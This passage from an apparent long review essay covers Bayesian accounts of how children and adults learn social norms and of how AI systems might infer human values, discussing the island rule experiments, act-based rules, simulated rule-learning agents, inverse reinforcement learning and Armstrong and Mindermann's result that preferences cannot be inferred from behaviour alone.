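| Adults | 80% | 48% | 2.4 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Children | 20% | 52% | 625 to 1 | 677 to 1 |
| Children | 80% | 55% | 2.4 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |

Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior in favour of rules that cover everyone. But no single prior fits both the 20% and 80% versions. Prior odds of 243 to 1 fit the 20% version, but they would have made an adult 99% sure of the broad rule in the 80% version, where only 48% of judgments were broad. Prior odds of 2.3 to 1 fit the 80% version, but they would have given the broad rule a probability of 0.4% in the 20% version, where 28% of judgments were broad.

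The percentages are shares of yes-or-no judgments, and nobody measured how confident each person was. If each adult chose the rule that seemed more likely, a share of 28% would mean that 28% of adults had prior odds above 625 to 1 that the rule applies to everyone, and a share of 48% would mean that nearly half had prior odds above 2.4 to 1. A population with widely varying priors could produce both figures, but only if many people were almost certain from the start that a rule about ribbons applies to everyone. That is possible if they never considered that the rule might depend on the group.

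Guessing probably also contributed. In the 20% version, about 10% of adults' judgments failed to apply the rule even to another Glerk with a ribbon. If those were guesses, about as many guesses should have applied the rule, so guessing could account for around 10 of the 28 percentage points.

People may also have given the examples less weight than the formula does. The formula treats them as four independent random draws, but an experimenter chose them, and someone who suspects that all four came from one group for a reason unrelated to the rule should learn less from them. If adults had almost no initial preference (1.06 to 1 for the broad rule) and gave the four examples together as much weight as 0.62 of one independent draw, the model would predict shares of 28%, 41% and 48%, compared with the observed 28%, 39% and 48%. This close fit is only weak evidence, since it uses two adjustable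 numbers to match three, but it shows that the results don't require a strong prior for broad rules.

Showing people eight offenders instead of four would help distinguish between these explanations. If adults give every example full weight and start with prior odds of 243 to 1, broad judgments in the 20% version should almost disappear. If they discount the examples as above, the share of broad judgments should fall only to about 13%.

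The children's results depended on age. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to the offenders' group alone in 17 of 51 usable trials when that group made up 20% of the island's population, and in 8 of 45 when it made up 80%. Five- and six-year-olds did so in only 4 of 47 and 7 of 45 trials, respectively. Most of these younger children applied the rule to everyone they were asked about, whatever the group's size. When asked to state the rule in their own words, however, children were more likely to limit it to one group in the 20% version. Partington and colleagues report that this held for the younger children too.

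Adults also judged a purple, spiky visitor called Zorg, who belonged to neither group. In the 20% version, they applied the rule to Zorg in 42% of judgments, compared with 28% for a Hibble. Neither a rule only for Glerks nor a rule for everyone would distinguish Zorg from a Hibble, so some adults must have been using another hypothesis. Perhaps they reasoned that the video could have shown Hibbles breaking the rule but didn't, whereas Zorg had not been there.

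Whatever the explanation, the size principle cannot be a learner's only bias. It always favours the smallest hypothesis that fits, which here is a rule against only the four ribbons in the video. To generalise, a learner must either give broader rules more prior probability or exclude the narrowest ones.

### Do children tie norms to groups automatically?

Partington and colleagues argued against the view that children don't need statistics to limit a rule to a group. On this view, just thinking of people as a group leads a child to assume that the group's members should do what they already do, and that this obligation applies only to them. Some of its defenders argue that this tendency evolved because people who quickly picked up their own community's habits could coordinate better with its members.

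The main evidence comes from experiments by Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho, who invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, that did different harmless things. In their 2017 study, children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a group member whose taste in music differed from the rest of the group's. This disapproval declined with age, and adults did not judge in the same way, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*.

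*Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* (2018) also reports the tendency in children aged 4 to 13 in mainland China. Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021), in *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, extended the finding from behaviour to beliefs. Across three studies with 303 participants, children aged four to nine and adults tended to disapprove of individuals whose beliefs differed from their group's.

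The age trends seem to conflict. Younger children were the most inclined to hold individuals to their group's ways in the 2017 study, but the least inclined to limit a rule to one group in the island study. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. First, the Hibbles and Glerks in the 2017 study behaved differently from each other, which is evidence that whatever governs the behaviour depends on the group, whereas the groups on the island dressed alike. Second, participants in the island study knew there was a rule and only had to work out its scope, while children in the 2017 study inferred what a group's members should do from what the group does, without anyone mentioning a rule.

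The island experiment is good evidence against the claim that children automatically limit every norm to a particular group, but it provides little evidence about why they turn regularities into norms. Partington and colleagues also report their earlier meta-analysis, covering 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, in which children's judgments about new groups were consistent with rational inference from the evidence the experimenters gave them. They argue that researchers had found "bias" partly because they compared children's judgments with chance, even though the evidence favoured a narrow rule.

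Children may see obligations between members of the same group as special. Rhodes and Chalik (2013) found that children thought harm between members of different groups was wrong because of explicit rules, but thought people had obligations to their own group regardless of such rules. A learner might therefore use statistics to judge how widely a rule about ribbons applies, but rely more on group membership for a rule about hitting.

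Children's step from "is" to "should" doesn't seem to be specific to social groups. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* (2021), 747 children aged four to nine and adults judged members of new kinds of animal as well as new social groups. In both cases, children said it was wrong for an individual to do something untypical. Animals don't require each other to eat the usual food, so we would not expect a mechanism that evolved to detect social norms to respond to an animal's eating habits.

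Tworek and Cimpian propose that people infer that common practices are good as a side effect of favouring explanations that appeal to a thing's own nature. For example, someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day may think of the beauty of roses rather than of history or marketing, and conclude that giving roses is good. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this proposal.

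Children do not always take this step with animals. In *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes*, Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes (2025) found that children overestimated how common features that help an animal function well are, but did not explicitly disapprove of animals that lacked them. They think that what American children hear and see about animals helps to perpetuate these idealised pictures, which suggests that experience affects even this very general tendency.

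### Why rules forbid acts

A learner must also work out what a rule forbids. Suppose a girl sees her brother told off for dropping a wrapper in the park. The rule could be that nobody may drop litter, or that everyone must keep the park free of litter. Only the second rule would require her to pick up somebody else's wrapper. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) call the first kind of rule act-based and the second consequence-based. People usually assume that a rule is act-based.

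Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, use the size principle to explain why a learner would infer an act-based rule rather than a consequence-based one. Dropping litter breaks both rules, but walking past it breaks only the consequence-based rule. Suppose people walk past litter three times for every time they drop some (an invented figure). The consequence-based rule then has four times as many possible breaches. If a girl sees three people told off and all three had dropped litter, the odds shift by a factor of 4^3, or 64, towards the act-based rule. If the consequence-based rule were in force, she would probably have seen someone told off for walking past.

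The explanation needs no innate distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and it predicts when people will learn broader rules. One telling-off for walking past a wrapper would rule out the narrow rule. May points out that people often wrong each other by failing to do something, such as paying a debt, washing the dishes or remembering a birthday. So a child's evidence does not always point to narrow rules, and the account also has to explain how children learn broad ones.

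Ayars and Nichols report that participants in the 2016 work inferred an act-based rule after seeing one person break it on purpose. With the invented figures above, one example shifts the odds by only four to one, so the participants may already have expected rules to be about acts. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis, a learned belief about what rules in general are like, though it could instead be innate.

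The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955. Suppose someone opens three bags of marbles and finds only red marbles in the first, only blue in the second and only green in the third. If she then draws one yellow marble from a new bag, she can reasonably expect the rest of that bag to be yellow, because she has learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds a single colour. In the same way, someone who has learned many rules, nearly all of them about acts, needs very little evidence to conclude that a new rule is also about acts.

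Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to test whether people form overhypotheses about rules. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, then saw evidence about a new one. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

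A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a learner at first thinks every possible fraction of consequence-based rules in some place is equally likely. After seeing n rules, k of them consequence-based, she should put the probability that the next one is consequence-based at (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 2/3 after one consequence-based rule and 4/5 after three. If she also counted 100 act-based rules from ordinary life, the probability after three would be only 4/105, or about 4%. The participants' sensitivity to three examples suggests that they treated the rules in the experiment as partly separate from those they already knew, just as a newcomer would if she expected a foreign country to have its own kind of rules.

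These studies show that people can revise their expectations about rules from very few examples, but not whether the original expectations were innate or learned, because experience could revise either kind. To find out, researchers would have to compare children who grew up with very different mixtures of rules.

Nichols's 2021 book *Rational rules* applies the same approach to other assumptions, such as the assumption that people may do whatever no rule forbids. According to May, Nichols thinks people could learn this from how others teach. An adult who lists prohibitions for a child would presumably have mentioned any other important ones, so the child can infer that everything else is allowed. This seems to conflict with the protest experiments, in which three-year-olds objected to actions that nobody had forbidden. Perhaps children learn the assumption later, or perhaps they treat a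 demonstration as a complete instruction but a list of prohibitions as exceptions to what is allowed.

Another assumption is about whether a norm holds everywhere or only in some places. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), found that people use agreement as evidence, and are more likely to think a claim is universally true if nearly everyone accepts it. According to May, Nichols compares this to an Australian child learning that July is in winter. If the child then hears people in films call July a summer month, she could conclude either that they are wrong or that the season depends on where one lives. The second conclusion is more plausible when many people disagree.

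### A norm as something that many people share

In the island experiment, the experimenters announced at the start that there was a rule. A child who sees her father walk around a new rug hears no such announcement, and cannot tell from one detour whether the family has a rule or he dislikes the rug. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people resolve this by assuming that desires vary from person to person but that a norm affects everyone in the situation. If the child's mother, brother and uncle also avoid the rug, a rule becomes much more likely than four separate dislikes.

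Suppose an observer in a foreign cafeteria wants to know whether diners are supposed to return their trays. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they are, and that one diner in five likes returning trays for its own sake. The table gives her other assumptions, and all the numbers are invented.

| Diner | Returns the tray if there is a norm | Returns the tray if there is no norm |
|---|---|---|
| Likes returning trays | 95% | 90% |
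| Does not like it | 70% | 10% |

She doesn't know which kind of diner she is watching, so she averages over both. If there is a norm, the probability that a diner returns the tray is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75. If there is none, it is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26. Each new diner who returns a tray therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by about 2.9. Her confidence that there is a norm rises from 20% to 42% after one such diner, 68% after two, and 86% after three.

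If she instead sees one diner return a tray on three different days, she ends up at only 43%. The first return suggested that this person might like returning trays, and someone who likes it will keep doing it. The model can separate a norm from a personal habit because three different diners are less likely to all have this unusual taste.

Suppose that after the three returns, a fourth diner leaves her tray on the table, and the observer's confidence in a norm falls from 86% to 67%. A stranger then tells the diner to take it back. If people object to 30% of abandoned trays where there is a norm and 2% where there is none, the objection multiplies the odds of a norm by 15 and raises the observer's confidence to 97%, higher than before the breach. A learner who only watched behaviour would have treated the fourth diner purely as evidence against a norm.

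Tan and Ong tested such inferences with 200 American adults and two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray in a restaurant, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street while Darcy looks on. Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the characters' desires were, and how people would act under each combination of the two. The researchers put these estimates into their models and compared the results with the conclusions other participants drew from what happened. As in the cafeteria example, people thought a norm was less likely to exist after someone breached it, and more likely again if someone objected.

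In the model that Tan and Ong favour, norms affect both what people want and what they do. Its inferences correlated closely with participants' average judgments, at 0.944 for trays and 0.934 for litter. A model without norms, which explained actions by desires alone, did equally well for trays but scored only 0.772 for the litter story. The models had only a small number of averages to match, and many participants were sure that the norms existed before they saw anyone act. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in an unfamiliar setting, where people would have to learn the norm from what they saw.

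By this reasoning, the three-year-olds who treated one adult's action as a rule would have needed a high prior, or they may have used a simpler process that doesn't consider the adult's desires.

### Simulated agents that learn and pass on norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built this assumption into computer agents. The agents live in a simulated orchard where they gain reward by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick an area nearly bare or let the river get dirty. Some agents are cleaners and others are farmers. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. A newcomer watched them without knowing the rules.

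The newcomer had a list of 68 possible rules. For each one, it worked out what the other agents would do if they pursued their own rewards while following that rule, then updated its belief in the rule using Bayes' theorem. If an agent walks around a tree full of apples on someone else's land, selfish planning alone explains this badly, so a rule against taking other people's apples becomes more probable. The newcomer also assumed that all the other agents already knew the rules, so it didn't have to work out what each of them believed about the rules.

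The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps of the simulation. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents have needed to learn norms by trial and error. The gain in speed is real, but the newcomer started with much of the answer. Its list contained the correct rules, it had a good model of how the orchard worked, and its designers had built in a preference for obeying any rule it believed in.

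The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had identified 83% of the five rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were among them. One false rule forbade moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. It also tended to accept several overlapping versions of a rule with different thresholds. It updated its belief in each rule separately, so its belief in one version could rise even when another version already explained what an agent did.

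The simulation shows that false rules can come from reasonable shortcuts, without any special eagerness to find norms. Three-year-olds who enforce rules that don't exist could be making similar mistakes, though the simulation does not show that they are. The newcomer also had trouble recognising a real rule, that farmers should pay cleaners in apples. Farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaners, and the newcomer could not distinguish a rule that people struggle to keep from one that doesn't exist. After 300 steps, it gave the rule a probability of only 0.4.

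Oldenburg and Tan then let agents die and replaced them with newcomers. A rule against taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because newcomers could learn it from everyone. Duties attached to a role disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a newcomer had at most one experienced agent in the same role to watch. In another simulation, three agents started without rules, and each tentatively followed rules it thought the others might hold. They converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

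None of these agents punished or praised anyone, so the simulations show that agents that already want to comply can learn the content of norms without sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan say that designers can often give machines that motive, and suggest that a language model could supply the prior over possible norms in place of a handwritten list.

### Learning how much weight to give other people

Many moral questions concern whose interests should count for more. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how a child could learn a community's answers from other people's choices. In their model, a person i values an outcome partly for what it brings them and partly for what it brings others:

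U_i = (1 − c_i) × R_i + c_i × Σ a_ij × R_j

Here R_i is the person's own welfare, R_j is the welfare of another person j, c_i is how much the person cares about others overall, and a_ij is how much weight j gets. The weights come mainly from general principles. Someone may give weight to relatives, members of the same group, people who have cooperated with them, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody. Concern for oneself is a sixth principle. For example, a cousin gets the weight for relatives plus the weight for everybody, while a stranger gets only the weight for everybody.

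Suppose a woman can give either 5 units of benefit to her cousin or 8 to a stranger, and chooses her cousin. If she chose without error, she must give her cousin more than 1.6 times the stranger's weight. An observer who has learned that she favours relatives can predict that she would also favour a nephew whom the observer has never met. Without the principles, the observer would have to learn the weight she gives each person separately. A community of 20 people would have 380 such weights, since each person could value each of the 19 others differently, but only 120 if each person had one weight for each of six principles.

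The model reduces the problem further by assuming that members of a group have similar principles. After observing a few people, the learner can estimate what is typical of their group and use that estimate as a prior for the other members. This is an overhypothesis about people's values rather than about rules. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a learner who saw mostly the choices of its relatives and its own group. The learner soon estimated their principles well but remained very uncertain about those of outsiders.

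"Sparse" here means that the learner sees little of each situation. No two choices were the same, but the simulations that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate used 500 to 2,000 of them, which a child could plausibly witness. The results do not show that anyone could learn a moral outlook from four or five examples. They also do not show that children learn in this way, because they come from simulated people.

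A learner can infer other people's values without sharing them, so the model adds two processes. First, the learner moves its own weights towards those of people it values, starting with a caregiver. If the caregiver cares about the whole group, the learner comes to value the group's other members and then learns from them too. Second, the learner changes its principles to fit its feelings about particular people. A father who looks down on gay people and then learns that his own child is gay can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to everybody. Such changes can spread through a simulated society over generations, even when nobody held the new values before.

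### What the models take for granted

Heyes cites work by Nichols and his colleagues to argue against an innate psychology dedicated to norms. If general statistical reasoning can explain why people read rules as being about acts, there is less need to posit an inborn moral grammar. She also cites evidence that people process norms with the same machinery they use for other things. When adults learn that others agree with their rating of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds much as it does to food or money. When adults judged what length was normal for an invented hunting tool, they blended the length it usually was with the length it ought to be.

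She also doubts that the fact that every society has norms shows that the means of learning them are innate. All societies face problems of cooperation, and people with the same general abilities could have found broadly similar solutions. Reading is also important in many societies, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it.

One nativist reply is that a Bayesian learner can only choose between hypotheses it can consider. To compare "nobody may drop litter" with "everyone must keep the park clean", a child must already have the concepts of agent, cause and prohibition, and the statistical account does not explain where these come from. Heyes herself says that Nichols's model assumes rich inherited resources, including the concepts of agent, intention and cause, although she regards none of these as specific to morality.

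They also object that showing how a child could learn something does not show that children do learn it that way. Nativists usually claim only that learning is an unlikely explanation given what children hear, so showing that it is possible does not refute their argument. To answer it, researchers would need to follow children from before they make a distinction until after, and record the evidence the children receive in between.

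Finally, nativists argue that the models explain only the simplest parts of morality. People also accept self-defence and provocation as justifications or excuses, blame carelessness as well as malice, and distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm. According to May, Nichols explains the last distinction by treating intended harms as a subset of foreseen harms, so the size principle again favours the narrow rule. But no experiment described here shows children acquiring a rule with several interacting exceptions from the examples they meet at home.

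Both sides accept that children bring something innate to the task, and the dispute is partly about whether it is specific to norms. May suggests that AI could provide evidence. If a system without built-in moral concepts failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this would count against Nichols's account. If it succeeded, this would weaken the claim that such learning requires an inborn grammar, but would not show that children learn the same way.

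The table sets out the biases in these models and experiments.

| Bias | What it would explain | Evidence | Could a learner acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size principle | How people limit a rule without being told whom it exempts | Adults and children of seven and eight inferred narrower rules when offenders came from a smaller group | It follows from Bayes' rule if examples come from within the rule, but the learner must have reason to assume that they do |
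| Rules cover everyone | Why people extend a rule beyond the group whose members broke it | People did so more often than an unbiased model predicts, though they may just have discounted the examples | Possibly, as an overhypothesis, but no study here tests this |
| Members should do what their group does | Why children disapprove of harmless differences | Children aged 4 to 13 in the United States and China, and similar judgments about animals | Possibly, since it may come from a general habit of explanation, and culture seems to affect related beliefs |
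| Rules forbid acts | Why a rule against causing harm seldom obliges people to prevent it | People infer it from one deliberate breach | Learning three rules of another kind changes the expectation, but its origin is unknown |
| Norms are shared and desires vary | How an observer separates a norm from a habit | Fits adults' average judgments about litter better than desires alone, and lets simulated agents learn quickly | Unknown, because the designers built it into the models |
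| People in a group weigh others' interests by similar principles | How a learner predicts choices about people it has never met | Simulations only | The model learns the weights but starts with the principles |

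## Formal results on inferring values without assumptions

The simulated newcomer in the orchard started with a list of possible rules, and the learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model started with a set of principles for weighing people's interests. AI researchers have also studied what a learner could infer without such assumptions if it could watch people indefinitely. Their results are mathematical, so more computing power or data cannot get around them. But each result applies only to a learner with certain observations and a certain task, and it is debatable whether today's AI systems fit those conditions.

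### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a program a reward function, which scores what happens, and the program learns by trial and error to earn a high total. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward function is hard to write for most of what people do. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which is easier to demonstrate than to describe in terms of what the rider is optimising.

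*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) shows how to work out what reward someone could be pursuing from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best way to earn it. Psychologists have used a similar method, inverse planning, to explain how toddlers infer goals.

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every action is consistent with whatever a person does, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore had to add preferences for some reward functions over others. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, one was for functions that give a reward in only a few situations.

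Ruling out the zero function still leaves many others. Suppose a man walks to work through a park (the numbers are invented). Reaching the office is worth 10 to him, and the bus would cost him 2. An observer might conclude instead that he gets 5 for setting out for the park, loses 5 for going on from it, and gets 10 at the office. With either function he earns 10 by walking and 8 by taking the bus, so he walks. In general, nobody can tell a reward function r from

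r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

by watching someone who acts optimally in one environment. Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and β is the weight given to rewards one step later. The function h can assign any number to each situation. In the example, it is 5 in the park and 0 elsewhere, and β is 1. Researchers call this change "shaping". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines rewards only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to a wider class of problems, and notes that behaviour also leaves open the rewards for cases that never occur.

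The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the park gate is locked, so anyone who sets out for the park ends up back at home. The man would take the bus, but a robot that had learned the other reward function would get a reward of 5 every time it set out for the park, so it would walk to the gate and back all day.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a count to explain why different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. With 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, a reward function has 40 unknown numbers. Behaviour determines only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in each situation must add up to one. An observer can supply the missing 10 by assuming the reward for one action in each situation. But if this assumption is wrong, the resulting model can fit all past behaviour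 perfectly and still make false predictions about a new environment.

More varied data can also resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine their rewards, apart from a constant. An observer who saw the man on the day the gate was locked would know that he does not value setting out for the park. Inverse reinforcement learning also works in practice for some tasks. In 2024, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

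These methods assume that people choose well, or are at least more likely to choose better options. Since people often make mistakes, a learner also needs to know which actions were mistakes.

### A planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without assuming that people choose well. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases, and an observer sees only the actions.

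Suppose a guest takes off her shoes at the door when she could have kept them on. At least three pairs of planner and reward are consistent with her choice.

| Planner | Reward for shoes off | Reward for shoes on | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Takes them off |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Takes them off |
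| Indifferent: takes off her shoes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Takes them off |

A robot designed to help her would act differently depending on which pair it assumed. It would take her shoes if she is rational and hand them back if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, nothing it did would matter to her.

Watching her at other doors would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and the same three explanations still fit. The first is a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward. The second reverses both the reward and the planner, which leaves her behaviour unchanged. The third gives every action the same reward and uses a planner that lists what she does. All three pairs make the evidence equally probable,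 so by Bayes' rule the odds between them never change, just as Mei's odds between a rule for everyone and a rule for guests stayed at three to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about unreliable rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the evidence.

They also give a less artificial example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have judged from the probabilities that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her goals in the two cases are opposites, but she does the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge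 that we could usually find out which goal she had by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but argue that we would rely on many assumptions about people to interpret what we saw.

The ambiguity here comes partly from what Alice believes about the cards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty in AI systems by examining which actions an AI might take in a new situation when its past behaviour fits several models of how the world works.

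### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle fails to rule out the anti-rational guest, absurd as she seems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

Running any correct planner-reward pair produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The indifferent planner with a flat reward comes close to this minimum because it adds only a few instructions to the behaviour program. The program for a sensible pair must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's behaviour takes a million bits to describe, the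 flat pair takes 100 more, and the sensible pair takes 1,000 more. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the flat pair by 2^900 to 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer because a description of human error needs so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring the simplest pair would fail even without this argument. A few more instructions can reverse both the planner and the reward in a program for the sensible pair, so the person's true goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

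The argument also depends on the programming language. The sensible pair would be the simplest in a language with a one-symbol command for it, but whoever designed that language would have built in the missing assumption. A neural network could have a similar bias if its training made human-like explanations easy for it to represent, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not rule this out.

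### What the result implies about built-in assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they plan, and that it cannot deduce these from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. For example, assuming that people usually do what they expect to get them what they want would already count strongly against the explanation that the guest is anti-rational.

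A system could get the assumptions it needs from its architecture, from its developers' choice of training data, or from people who answer its questions. The result therefore does not imply that the assumptions must be innate, written down by a programmer, or similar to a child's. The result is also not specific to norms. An assumption that people are fairly competent would help a learner infer what someone wants from a vending machine as much as what a household expects at the door.

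Armstrong and Mindermann make the stronger claim that people must share priors "that are not learned from observations". They infer this from the fact that people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. But children have evidence that an outside observer lacks. A girl who knocks over a glass while reaching for a biscuit knows that she wanted the biscuit and hit the glass by accident. If she assumes that other people work roughly as she does, she can begin to separate their goals from their accidents. Her assumption is much less specific than an inborn mechanism for detecting norms.

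The result also matters less to a learner that only has to predict or imitate. A newcomer who wants to fit in can take off his shoes without working out why the guest took off hers. The right pair matters when a system must do something better than people do, or act for them in situations where it has no behaviour to copy.

### No free lunch, but a cheap one

The better-known no free lunch theorem also shows that learners need a bias. In one version, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible problems with yes-or-no answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) attributes this version to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer.

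Suppose a learner knows whether guests must take off their shoes in seven of the eight houses on a street. For every possible street where the eighth house has the rule, there is an otherwise identical street where it doesn't. Whatever the learner predicts from the first seven houses will be right for one of these streets and wrong for the other. Predicting that the eighth house will be like its neighbours is therefore no more accurate, on average over all possible streets, than tossing a coin.

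Goldblum and colleagues argue that a learner that favours simple patterns can do well on many different problems, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Real data usually have a lot of pattern, while almost all possible sets of data have none. They therefore disagree with people who take the no free lunch theorem to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, which would imply that value learning needs assumptions about values. They found a preference for simple patterns in language models, including untrained ones. Image-recognition networks also learned to predict airline delays from tables of figures that the researchers had rearranged as pictures. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also discusses Occam's razor as a response to the theorem.

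So the no-free-lunch theorem is poor support for giving AI a child's assumptions about social life, since a general preference for simplicity is enough to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is harder to avoid. Favouring simplicity helps with prediction because simple patterns tend to continue, but the rational and anti-rational models of the guest always make the same predictions. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that this would not matter in physics, where someone could use either of two theories with identical predictions. It matters for preferences because a helper would act on the ones it inferred.

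### Learning how people go wrong

One reply is that a learner can learn the missing assumption from earlier data, as people seem to do when they form overhypotheses about rules. If people plan in similar ways across many tasks, and the learner knows what they wanted in some of those tasks, it can learn what mistakes they tend to make. It can then allow for these mistakes when it infers what people want in other tasks.

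*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 kinds of simulated person who moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. A neural network had to infer which squares each one valued. The researchers then measured what percentage of the best possible score a perfect planner would get using the inferred values.

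| What the network started with | Average score |
|---|---|
| A fixed assumption that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| A fixed assumption that people are more likely to choose better actions | 79.7% |
| Examples in which it knew what people wanted | 89.5% |
| Perfect planning as a starting point, which it then adjusted to fit behaviour | 86.4% |
| No assumption about planning, only behaviour | 2.6% |

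The network inferred values best when it also learned people's biases, but only if it had some known goals or started from the assumption that people are nearly rational. With neither, it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Yet this version was better at predicting behaviour. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their actions on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from perfect planning. Its score for inferring values was also the same for all 12 kinds of person, which suggests that the values it inferred did not depend on their behaviour. It may have learned to predict actions while ignoring the reward, like the indifferent planner in the door example.

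This is a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann describe, although the people were simulated and the tasks simple. The assumption that worked was also much more modest than a child's supposed knowledge of norms. But Shah and colleagues' networks planned imprecisely. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, while the network given examples with known goals scored 86.9%.

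In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a built-in model of how people plan. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The demonstrations showed only gestures towards that place, with nothing being picked up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that used standard imitation methods ended up no closer than they began.

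This is good evidence that a general-purpose network can learn how behaviour relates to goals. But in the main robot experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with their true rewards. When the labels did not cover every situation the robot might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards the robot could earn by doing the wrong thing. The method also requires the people it serves to behave like those in the training data.

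The researchers knew the true rewards because the tasks were simulations with predefined rewards. For real people, someone has to judge what the goals were, which is sometimes easy. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win, which made it possible to infer what they believed about their serves. Goals are harder to judge at a dinner party, which has no score. If the people who label those goals misunderstand them, the learner will learn the same mistakes.

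Another proposal takes the assumptions from human judgment. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives the example of a person who reads written descriptions of dog breeds and judges how likely it is that a photo shows a husky. A model then learns to imitate such judgments, so its conclusions depend on what people think the descriptions imply. Using this method to learn values would still require choosing whose judgments to imitate.

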